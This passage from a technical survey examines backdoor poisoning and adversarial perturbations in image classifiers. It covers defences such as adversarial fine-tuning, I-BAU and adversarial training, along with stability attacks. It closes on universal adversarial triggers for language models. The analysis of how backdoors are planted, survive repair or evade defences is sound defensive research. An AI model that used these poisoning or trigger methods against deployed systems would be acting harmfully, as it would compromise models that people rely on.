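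$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt2 - 1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2 - 1)^2 + (1+q)^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{\ell\,|P|^2\,(e^{\tau} + K)}.$$

The bound gets stronger as $q$ shrinks, which happens when the attacker poisons more images, uses a stronger trigger, or attacks a model with a larger margin. With $q = 1$, the component along the trigger is at least 0.20 of the perturbation's length. In the limit $q \to 0$, the bound reaches

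$$\frac{\sqrt2 - 1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2 + 1}} \approx 0.383.$$

The theorem allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees (a cosine of 0.38) between the perturbation and the trigger, however strong the backdoor is. At that angle, the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the trigger has 92% of the perturbation's length.

A component of 0.383 is still about twenty times what chance would produce. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given pattern. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a backdoor pulls perturbations towards its trigger. Niu and colleagues go further and call the perturbation "very similar" to the trigger. The theorem gives only a minimum, so this may be true in practice, but they haven't proved it.

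### A conflicting result

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 models and found that the target class was among the least common wrong answers. For a model with a warp backdoor, it made up 1.03% of the answers, below the 10% that an even spread over ten classes would give.

Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and most images are not near the inputs that activate the backdoor. They conclude that if a class is rare among adversarial examples, a defender can't take this as evidence that the model has no backdoor for that class.

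The table compares the two sets of experiments on CIFAR-10. The poison rate and attack budget in the middle column come from the 2022 version of the work.

| | Niu and colleagues; Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of untargeted attacks that reach the target class | Over 40% | 1.03% for the warp, no preference for the others |
| Poison rate | 10% | 5% or 10% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94–95% | 79% |
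| ASR of the patch | 100% | 97.3% |
| ASR of the blended trigger | 100% | 84.0% |
| ASR of the warp | 99.5% | 60.3% |
| Attack budget | Set separately for each backdoor | 8/255 per pixel |
| Target class | Each of the ten in turn | Always the first |

The poison rate probably does not explain the difference, since both groups used 10%. The choice of target class does not explain it either, because Niu and colleagues also found the effect with the first class as the target. A weak backdoor might explain the result for the warp, which worked on only 60% of images in the 2026 experiments. It does not explain why untargeted attacks also did not favour the target class of the patch, which worked on 97%.

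The way the models were trained is a more likely cause. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data), and the resulting models misclassified about a fifth of clean images. If the boundaries between natural classes run close to many images, an attack can push an image into an ordinary wrong class with a very small change, without using the backdoor.

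The attack budget may also matter. Mu and colleagues say they chose the attack settings separately for each backdoor. A larger budget could move an image past the nearest wrong class and into the target class, and settings tuned to each backdoor could make the effect look more general than it is. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the training and the budget on otherwise identical backdoored models. Until then, the attraction that Niu and colleagues call "ubiquitous" is better regarded as occurring in some backdoored models.

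### Targeted attacks and the missing control

When Abad and colleagues told PGD to aim for the backdoor's target class, it usually succeeded. They also designed a feature-guided attack, which makes use of the *backdoor direction*

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the model's average activations on images with and without the trigger. The attack looks for a perturbation that produces the target class and also moves the activations along $d$. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The input-aware backdoor uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

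| Backdoor | Targeted PGD, 8/255 | Targeted PGD, 32/255 | Feature-guided attack, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Blended pattern | 97.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Warp | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 22.3% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

Abad and colleagues call the successful perturbations "alternative triggers" and conclude that a backdoor creates a region of the model's activations that many different patterns can reach. They compare their feature-guided attack, which had a 100% success rate on the warp model, with untargeted PGD, which had a 1.03% success rate. But targeted PGD also reached 100%, so the gain comes from having a target. With a perturbation limit of 32/255, targeted PGD matched or slightly outperformed the feature-guided attack on all four backdoors, and the same was true on two harder datasets.

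Abad and colleagues did not run the same targeted attack on a clean model. They tested clean models only by adding the original triggers, which had almost no effect. This shows that those triggers depend on the backdoor, but not that the "alternative triggers" do. Targeted attacks also succeed on clean models, more than 90% of the time in the tests by Shan and colleagues and almost always in Nakkiran's. Success rates of 97% to 99% on a backdoored model are therefore what one would expect without a backdoor.

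The paper's definition of the backdoor region makes this problem worse. It first describes the region as some part of the activations that the model assigns to the target class, but later defines it as all of them:

$$R_t = \{z : h(z) = t\},$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations $z$ into an answer. On this definition, a genuine photograph of an airplane is in the backdoor region if "airplane" is the target class. So is every successful targeted adversarial example, including those of a clean model.

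The backdoor direction may be more specific. When Abad and colleagues moved the activations of clean images along $d$, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. The feature-guided attack also moved activations further along $d$ than targeted PGD did. But $d$ points from average images towards images that the model assigns to the target class, so part of it may point towards genuine members of that class. Comparing $d$ with the direction towards clean images of the target class would show how much of it belongs to the backdoor. The "alternative triggers" are also computed separately for each image, so in the terms used here they are ordinary targeted perturbations. Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal ones to future work.

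On the model with the input-aware backdoor, targeted PGD at 8/255 reached the target class on only 22.3% of images, much less often than one would expect on a clean model. The backdoor itself works on 88% of images, so a backdoor can evidently be effective even when small perturbations rarely reach its target class.

### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

If the adversarial examples of a backdoored model resemble triggered images, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can use them instead. Niu and colleagues take a small set of clean images, compute an untargeted perturbation for each, and fine-tune the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels. They then fine-tune on the clean images to restore the model's accuracy. In their account, the first round of fine-tuning teaches the model that something like the trigger can occur with any label, which breaks the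 trigger's association with the target class.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on clean images alone. Both methods used the same kind of clean set, about 5% of the size of the training data. Before repair, the ASR was 99% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 86% to almost 100% on the ten ImageNet classes.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning | ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning | ImageNet, adversarial fine-tuning |
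|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 6.5% | 1.1% | 95.8% | 1.7% |
| Blended pattern | 11.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Stripes | 4.1% | 1.4% | 63.6% | 0.7% |
| Input-aware | 8.8% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Warp | 12.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning already removed most of each backdoor's effect, so the adversarial examples can explain only the rest of the reduction. The patch and stripe backdoors on ImageNet provide stronger evidence because they largely survived ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 4.6 points on ImageNet.

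These results fit the idea that adversarial examples substitute for the trigger, but they don't prove it. Training on perturbed images also makes a model less sensitive to small changes in general, including faint triggers, so the repair could work even if few untargeted attacks make the model predict the target class.

A longer version of the method needs no clean data. It alternates between repairing the model and removing suspicious images from the defender's dataset, which may contain poisoned images. An image is suspicious if the original model and the partly repaired one produce very different outputs for it. On CIFAR-10, this version reduced the ASR of all five backdoors to between 0.3% and 1.4%. In a test with 5,000 training images poisoned by AdvDoor, an attack whose trigger is a targeted UAP, it found 4,988 of them. SPECTRE, a defence that looks for statistical outliers, found 2,740.

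### Unlearning universal and shared perturbations

A classic trigger works on almost every image, which makes a universal perturbation a closer substitute than a separate perturbation for each image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, built a repair method called I-BAU around this similarity. In its basic form, the problem it solves is

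$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x+v, y)\right].$$

A single perturbation $v$ must raise the loss as much as possible across all the images, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. The inner problem is therefore to find an untargeted UAP, and the outer problem is to train the model to resist it.

According to Wei and colleagues, alternating between finding the worst perturbation and updating the weights gives very unstable results. I-BAU accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Zeng and colleagues tested it against eleven backdoor attacks on two datasets and found that it did about as well as the best of six other defences, and usually better.

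Other researchers got less consistent results with I-BAU. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, it left an ASR of at most 5% on traffic signs, 2% to 17% on CIFAR-10, and 1% to 56% on the ten ImageNet classes. Wei and colleagues point out that the method assumes one trigger works on every image, so it isn't guaranteed to work against triggers that vary with the image. This doesn't explain the failures, because the worst result on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was for the blended pattern, which is the same on every image. For the warp, which changes each image differently, I-BAU reduced the ASR to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet.

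Wei and colleagues instead ask which adversarial examples matter for repair. Repair doesn't require removing all of them, and they found that plain adversarial training lowers accuracy a lot and makes the backdoor's success rate fluctuate during repair. If a triggered image makes the original backdoored model predict $t$ and still activates the backdoor after repair, the repaired model also predicts $t$. The image is then a *shared* adversarial example, which both models misclassify in the same way. Adversarial examples that fool only the repaired model, or that the two models misclassify differently, can't be triggered images of this kind.

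Shared Adversarial Unlearning searches for perturbations that fool a backdoored model and the copy being repaired in the same way. It then trains the copy to classify the perturbed images correctly, or at least differently from the original. It matched or outperformed six other defences against seven backdoor attacks. If the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, every triggered image that still fools the copy is one of these shared adversarial examples. But some shared adversarial examples exploit natural weaknesses that the copy started with, not the backdoor, so some of the training goes towards fixing those.

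### Other patterns that work after repair

All these studies judge a repair mainly by the ASR of the original trigger. Abad and colleagues argue that this is too narrow a test, because a repaired model may still respond to other patterns. They repaired CIFAR-10 models with two existing defences, BAN and neural attention distillation (NAD), and then ran their feature-guided attack on the repaired models. BAN fine-tunes a model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean teacher.

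| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Feature-guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Feature-guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After the defences were applied, the original triggers' success rates mostly fell to around 10%, which is chance, but the feature-guided attack still reached the target class on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

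The missing control matters even more here because a perfectly repaired model would behave like a clean one, and targeted attacks on undefended clean models often succeed on more than 90% of images. Success rates of 63% to 87% could therefore occur even if the repair were complete. The paper also gives two different default budgets for the feature-guided attack, 8/255 and 32/255, which makes it harder to compare these figures with results from clean models.

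Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on the feature-guided perturbations with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, new perturbations within 8/255 still succeeded on 95% to 99% of images when the trigger was the patch, the blended pattern or the warp. The perturbations used in the fine-tuning also kept an ASR above 95%, so fine-tuning had hardly made the models more resistant even to those. This kind of fine-tuning, on perturbations computed in advance, is therefore ineffective, and it would probably be just as ineffective on a clean model.

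The general warning is still reasonable. Sun and colleagues, using clean models as a control, showed that a patch backdoor responds to patterns other than its trigger, so a repair could suppress the original patch and miss some of the others. To test for this, a researcher could run the same targeted attack on the repaired model and on clean models, aiming at each class in turn. If part of the backdoor survived, its target class should be easier to reach than the other classes, by a larger margin than in the clean models. Trigger inversion similarly looks for a class that is easier to reach than the others.

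## How adversarial training affects backdoors and universal perturbations

The repair methods above work on a model that has already been trained. A developer can also use adversarial training from the start, perturbing every training image while keeping its label. This protects the model well against universal perturbations within the size limit used in training, but its effect on backdoors varies much more. In different experiments, it raised one trigger's success rate from 4% to 65% and cut another's from 98% to 5%.

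### Universal perturbations

A model that resists every change within a budget also resists any universal one, because a universal perturbation is a change that many images share. PGD training does not guarantee resistance to universal perturbations, but it comes close in practice. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, computed UAPs of up to 8/255 per pixel against several CIFAR-10 models. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 9.2%, while a PGD-trained model's fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%. Per-image perturbations do far more damage to PGD-trained models, cutting accuracy to 46% in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. PGD training therefore leaves a model vulnerable to many perturbations computed for single images, but to few that work across images. This protection depends on using a strong enough attack during training. A model trained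 on perturbations from a single gradient step dropped to 51.0% accuracy under a UAP.

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by eight points, and it took a lot of computing time because it needs several gradient steps per image at every update. A developer who worries only about UAPs can train against them directly. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that adding precomputed UAPs to the training images helps only marginally, presumably because an attacker can compute a new UAP against the new model. Shafahi and colleagues instead kept a single perturbation throughout training and updated it along with the model. For each batch of images, they moved the weights one step to lower the loss and the perturbation one step to raise it. In 2018, this took about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and a version that computed both gradients together took hardly any more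 than ordinary training. I-BAU solves the same min-max problem to repair a backdoored model.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a UAP affects some classes more than others. On CIFAR-10, one UAP lowered accuracy on every class except "bird", which fits the earlier finding that UAPs push images towards a few dominant labels. The paper therefore uses a separate perturbation for each class during training. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18.

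| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, with UAP | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, with UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 20.9% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| PGD, per image | 83.8% | 82.6% | 56.2% | 54.7% |
| One universal perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| One perturbation per class | 93.6% | 93.0% | 70.3% | 68.2% |

Of the three defences, PGD training gives the lowest accuracy under a UAP, but the UAP accounts for less than two points of the loss. The rest of the loss is already present on clean images. Universal training lowers clean accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and by six or seven on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes.

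*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports a similar reduction in training time for UAPs that still work after an image has been rotated, shifted or rescaled. Training against them took 12 minutes and resulted in an attack success rate of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 48 minutes, 0.2% and 83.5% for standard adversarial training. Universal training is faster because it doesn't train the model to resist per-image perturbations.

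On ImageNet, UAPs are usually larger, around 10/255. Shafahi and colleagues considered per-image training infeasible at that size, but universal training was feasible. On ten ImageNet classes, Benz and colleagues raised a large network's accuracy under a UAP from 49.6% to 90.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 91.0%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a newer method that also trains on class-specific perturbations, to avoid the excess changes that a fully universal perturbation brings in from other classes.

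### Adversarial training on poisoned data

A backdoor attacker alters the training data before adversarial training begins, whereas a UAP attacker acts after the model has been trained on clean data. Adversarial training treats every label as correct, including those in the data that the backdoor attacker has altered.

Suppose an attacker adds a pattern $p$ to photographs of birds and labels them "truck". In ordinary training, the model must answer "bird" for a clean photograph $x$ and "truck" for $x+p$, and it can easily do both. In adversarial training, each answer must also hold after any change in the allowed set $S$. If $S$ contains both $p$ and $-p$, these requirements conflict, because the model must also answer "bird" for $x+p$ and "truck" for $x+p-p=x$. Clean birds outnumber poisoned ones, so the model does best by answering "bird" for both, even though this contradicts the poisoned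 labels. If $p$ is too large for $S$, the requirements need not conflict, and the model can learn the trigger.

Manoj and Blum turned this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose the trainer can minimise the error under attack on the training set, has enough data, and allows for every trigger the attacker might use. Then the trainer either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or sees an unusually high training error, which reveals the poisoning. They also proved that, under similar assumptions, a method for learning a backdoor-resistant classifier can be turned into a method for filtering out poisoned examples, and vice versa.

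They tested the first result on MNIST in 2021 by adding an X that changed pixels by at most 0.3 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and changing the labels. With ordinary training, the backdoor's success rate was 100% at every poison rate from 5% to 30%. With PGD training and a budget of 0.3, it was at most 2% for poison rates up to 20%, and 3% to 6% at 30%. This held for all ten target digits. The warning sign, a higher error under attack on the training set, also appeared. With 0 as the target digit, this error was 9% without poison, 13% with 5% poison and 41% with 30%. A trainer who knows what error to expect could reject the more heavily poisoned sets.

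### A patch that becomes more effective

Weng, Lee and Wu found the opposite effect in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They put a small patch in the corner of some target-class images without changing the labels. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They then trained one network normally and another with PGD, using budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

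| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Accuracy under PGD attack | ASR of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

With adversarial training, the attack also needed less poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set gave an ASR of 15.2% with ordinary training and 88.9% with adversarial training. At the original poison rate of 5%, adversarial training raised the ASR of even a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. IBP, a certified defence that trains a network on guaranteed bounds for its outputs, also raised the ASR on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

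Weng and colleagues explain this using the account of Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that an adversarially trained model relies more on robust features, and that a high-contrast patch is a robust feature in the poisoned data. They support this with maps of how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, which follow recognisable shapes for the adversarially trained network.

Whether the poisoned images are correctly labeled probably matters as well. Turner and colleagues made clean-label triggers more effective by adding adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images, and adversarial training similarly perturbs every image at every step. A perturbation of 8/255 can obscure the non-robust evidence that an image shows a truck, but it barely alters a black-and-white patch, so the patch becomes one of the most reliable features left for predicting the label.

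Weng and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own explanation. Their *channel trigger* sets the blue values in a small region to zero, which people barely notice, and they regard it as a non-robust feature. Adversarial training still raised its ASR from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. The counterexample is much weaker if robustness depends on the adversary's budget rather than on what people see. Setting a blue value of 120 to zero changes it by 120/255, and an adversary with a budget of 8/255 can undo only a fifteenth of that. By the formal definition, the channel trigger may well be robust, except in images that already have little blue in that region.

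Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training made it much easier to backdoor but no more robust, which does not fit so easily with the other results. The patch's ASR rose from 64.1% to 99.6%, while the network's accuracy under attack stayed at 0%.

### Filtering and repair

Weng and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects defences against backdoors. Two of these defences, spectral signatures and activation clustering, remove training images with unusual activations. The table shows the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that the attacker had poisoned.

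| Poison rate | Spectral signatures, dirty-label and ordinary training | Spectral signatures, clean-label and adversarial training | Activation clustering, dirty-label and ordinary training | Activation clustering, clean-label and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 24.4% | 10.6% | 100% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The figures for adversarial training are no better than chance. All the clean-label poison is in the target class, which makes up a tenth of the data, so a 5% poison rate means half of that class is poisoned. Removing images from the class at random would score 50%, 10% and 5%.

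Repairing a backdoored model after training worked better if the model had been adversarially trained. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tuned the model to ignore it. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary model and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rates after repair were 39.8% and 4.0%, respectively. The trigger recovered from the adversarially trained model also looked more like the real watermark. Similarly, Sun and colleagues could see a trigger's colours when they attacked a smoothed classifier.

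In both comparisons, the ordinary models had dirty-label backdoors and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label backdoors, so the labels, rather than adversarial training, could explain some or all of the difference.

### Other budgets and other perturbations

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argued that Weng and colleagues had tested too narrow a range of training methods. They repeated the clean-label patch experiment on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack success rate rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero and clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

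The size of the trigger doesn't easily explain the collapse. The patch was a checkerboard, whose pixels typically change by far more than 16/255, so it should still have been a robust feature. Perhaps training at this budget was so demanding that the network stopped learning small details in general, as its low accuracy suggests. Few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy to remove a backdoor they only suspect.

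The kind of perturbation mattered more than the budget. *Spatial* adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels instead of changing their values, reduced the patch's ASR to 3.03%, with an accuracy of 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels easily distorts a patch, so the model cannot rely on its exact form. Random movements that lowered accuracy by as much still left an ASR of 45%, so the movements have to be adversarial.

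For triggers that cover the whole image, the ranking is reversed. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 cut the attack success rate of a blended cartoon cat trigger from 98.5% to 4.56%, while spatial adversarial training left it at around 80%. Warping triggers were fragile under every kind of adversarial training tested.

Since a developer does not know what trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with a budget of 2/255, and on small spatial changes. The table compares this combination with other defences on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks.

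| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Needs clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% | |
| Combined adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.44% | No |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% | Yes |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% | 79.0% | Yes |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.5% | 61.2% | No |
| Training with clipped, noisy gradients | 70.7% | 75.5% | No |

Combined training was the most consistent, with an attack success rate (ASR) below 6% for all seven attacks, but it lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 20 points. The average ASR there was 5.5%, but a blended random pattern still reached 22.9%. Neural attention distillation is a strong alternative for anyone with some clean data.

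Gao and colleagues also tried to design an attack that anticipates adversarial training. Its attack success rate never exceeded 3% against the adversarially trained model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same attack reached at most 49% against an ordinary model, so a better attack might succeed more often.

### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory when the experiments stand side by side.

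| Study | Labels | Trigger | Adversarial training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Changed | X, at most 0.3 per pixel | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 0–2% (poison rate up to 20%) |
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | Correct | Patch, 3 by 3 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Patch, 3 by 3 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Patch, 3 by 3 | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | 100% |
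| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Patch, 3 by 3 | Spatial | 3.0% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Changed | Blended picture | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 4.6% |

The adversarial training budget best explains the contrast between the two MNIST studies. Manoj and Blum's X trigger fits within the budget. If Weng and colleagues' patch turned black pixels white, it changed them by 1, which is more than three times the budget.

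Labels explain why Weng and colleagues saw attack success increase. After ordinary training, a clean-label patch succeeds much less often than a dirty-label patch, which already works almost every time, so adversarial training can increase the clean-label patch's success rate more. Dirty labels do not make a patch easier to remove, however. Gao and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ training alone was also ineffective against a dirty-label patch.

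The blended picture probably exceeded its training budget too, so the size of the pixel changes does not explain everything. Even at a blending weight of 0.1, a white part of the picture changes a black pixel by about 25/255, six times the budget of 4/255. How the trigger is spread out may also matter. A blended picture gives weak evidence at thousands of pixels, and small changes to those pixels can add up to counteract it. The same small changes barely affect a patch, which gives strong evidence at nine pixels.

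*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks much more accurate under PGD attack but did not lower Grond's attack success rate, even though it should work well against such a trigger. A trigger larger than the training budget would explain this. Otherwise, the result is evidence against the idea that a backdoor disappears once its trigger fits within the budget.

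Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a close relative of adversarial training. For a small $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2,$$

so adversarial training in effect penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. Granziol penalised the square of that length. For kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples and can serve as a model of very wide networks, the penalty provably weakens a dirty-label backdoor, but it also makes the model fit its training data less closely. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-shaped trigger, a stronger penalty lowered both the ASR and the accuracy on clean images. Random crops and flips did not stop the backdoor by themselves, but they helped considerably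 in combination with the penalty.

Researchers have also looked for guarantees that do not depend on how well PGD works. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies models against clean-label backdoors whose trigger stays within an $\ell_2$ limit. On a reduced MNIST task, it guarantees correct answers on more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training set is poisoned. An earlier method, RAB, gives no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% is poisoned. Such guarantees are still far weaker than the protection measured in experiments.

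### Natural triggers in robust models

If adversarial training removes non-robust features, it should also remove the natural triggers that depend on them. In 2022, Tao and colleagues tested this on five ResNet-50 models that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different $\ell_2$ budgets. At small budgets, they still found natural patches with an attack success rate above 70%. At a budget of 5.0, a patch had to exceed their size limit for a natural trigger to work, but the model's clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary model.

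Unsurprisingly, patches survive adversarial training, which gives no guarantee against perturbations much larger than those used in training. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 19, well beyond any of these budgets.

Tao and colleagues also searched for triggers that alter an image's internal features, much as a photo filter or a change of style does. The best one had an ASR of 20% on the model trained with a budget of 1.0, but 60% on the model trained with 3.0. They conclude that more adversarial robustness does not necessarily mean fewer natural triggers. However, there was only one model per budget, so the increase could come from differences between training runs or from a luckier search.

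### Poisoning that strengthens non-robust features

An attacker can also undermine adversarial training without planting a trigger. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this with *stability attacks* in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* They slightly altered every training image but left its label unchanged, and adversarial training no longer produced a robust model.

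Their theoretical example has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One robust feature has mean $y$, and many weak features have mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Suppose the training budget is $\varepsilon = 2\eta$. On clean data, the adversary in the training loop can shift each weak feature to a mean of $(\eta - \varepsilon)y = -\eta y$, so the model learns to ignore them. Now the attacker shifts every weak feature in the training data by $\varepsilon$ towards the correct class. In training, the worst case becomes

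$$(\eta + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon = \eta,$$

which is still positive. The weak features seem robust, and adversarial training gives them the same weight as ordinary training would. At test time, the data are clean again, an adversary can reverse the weak features, and the model fails. In this example, accuracy under attack can fall below 1%, while training on clean data could have given more than 99%.

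On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 8/255 to the training images had a milder effect. An adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD attack fell from 50.6% to 37.6%, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. Raising the perturbation budget used in adversarial training from 8/255 to 14/255 brought accuracy under attack back up to 52.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%. Tao, Feng and colleagues prove that doubling the budget is always enough in principle.

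This attack differs from a backdoor because it lowers robustness in general and has no target class, but it works for the same reason as an oversized patch. In adversarial training, whether a feature counts as robust depends on the training data, so an attacker who controls those data can make a fragile or meaningless feature appear robust.

### A formal trade-off

Weng and colleagues described adversarial robustness and backdoor robustness as at odds. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) tried to make this relation precise for any classification task. They treat backdoors as *watermarks*, which let a model's owner recognise copies, and prove that every learnable task allows at least one of three things.

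In a watermark, the owner releases an accurate model and keeps a set of secret inputs that look like ordinary data. Anyone who uses the released model gets too many of these inputs wrong and has no efficient way to notice or fix this, while someone who trained a model independently can answer them correctly. An adversarial defence either answers an attacker's inputs with few errors or detects that it is under attack. A transferable attack is a set of inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every model that a defender with similar computing resources could train.

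The proof describes a game between a player who plants watermarks and one who tries to remove them. If the second player has a good enough strategy, a defender can run that strategy on incoming inputs and raise an alarm when the strategy's answers differ too often from the model's. If the second player has no such strategy, the first player has either a watermark or a transferable attack. The theorem guarantees a defence only against attackers with roughly the square root of the defender's computing resources.

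A task can allow both a watermark and a defence, so "at least one" is a weaker claim than a trade-off. Głuch and colleagues construct such tasks with bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Their defences also detect attacks rather than use adversarial training, and their triggers must be indistinguishable from ordinary data, so a white square in the corner does not qualify. The theorem therefore does not predict or explain the rise from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, which depends on a particular training method and on a patch too large for that method's budget.

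## Universal triggers and backdoors in language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. An attacker can darken a pixel in an image by 8/255 but can't make a similarly small change to an embedding, because hardly any nearby point corresponds to a token. The attacker can only add, remove or swap whole tokens, so the perturbation budget is measured in tokens, and anyone who reads the input can see the change.

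Universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) and backdoor triggers are harder to tell apart by their form in text than in images. In text, both are usually short phrases added to the input. In images, a UAP is usually a faint pattern over the whole picture, while a backdoor trigger can be a bright patch.

### Universal phrases for untampered models

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted UAPs to text. They call their phrases "triggers", but nobody had tampered with the models, so in the terms used here these are natural triggers. They looked for a short phrase $v$ that solves

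$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, v \oplus x, t)\right],$$

where $v \oplus x$ is the input with the phrase attached. This is the search for a targeted UAP with a limit on length instead of $\varepsilon$. Since tokens can't move gradually, the search uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, and then tries the most promising ones.

| Task | Added text | Result |
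|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews, positive | Three words | Accuracy falls from 86.2% to 29.1% |
| Judging film reviews, negative | Three words | Accuracy falls from 86.6% to 23.6% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | One word | 99.4% of sentences that do follow count as contradictions |
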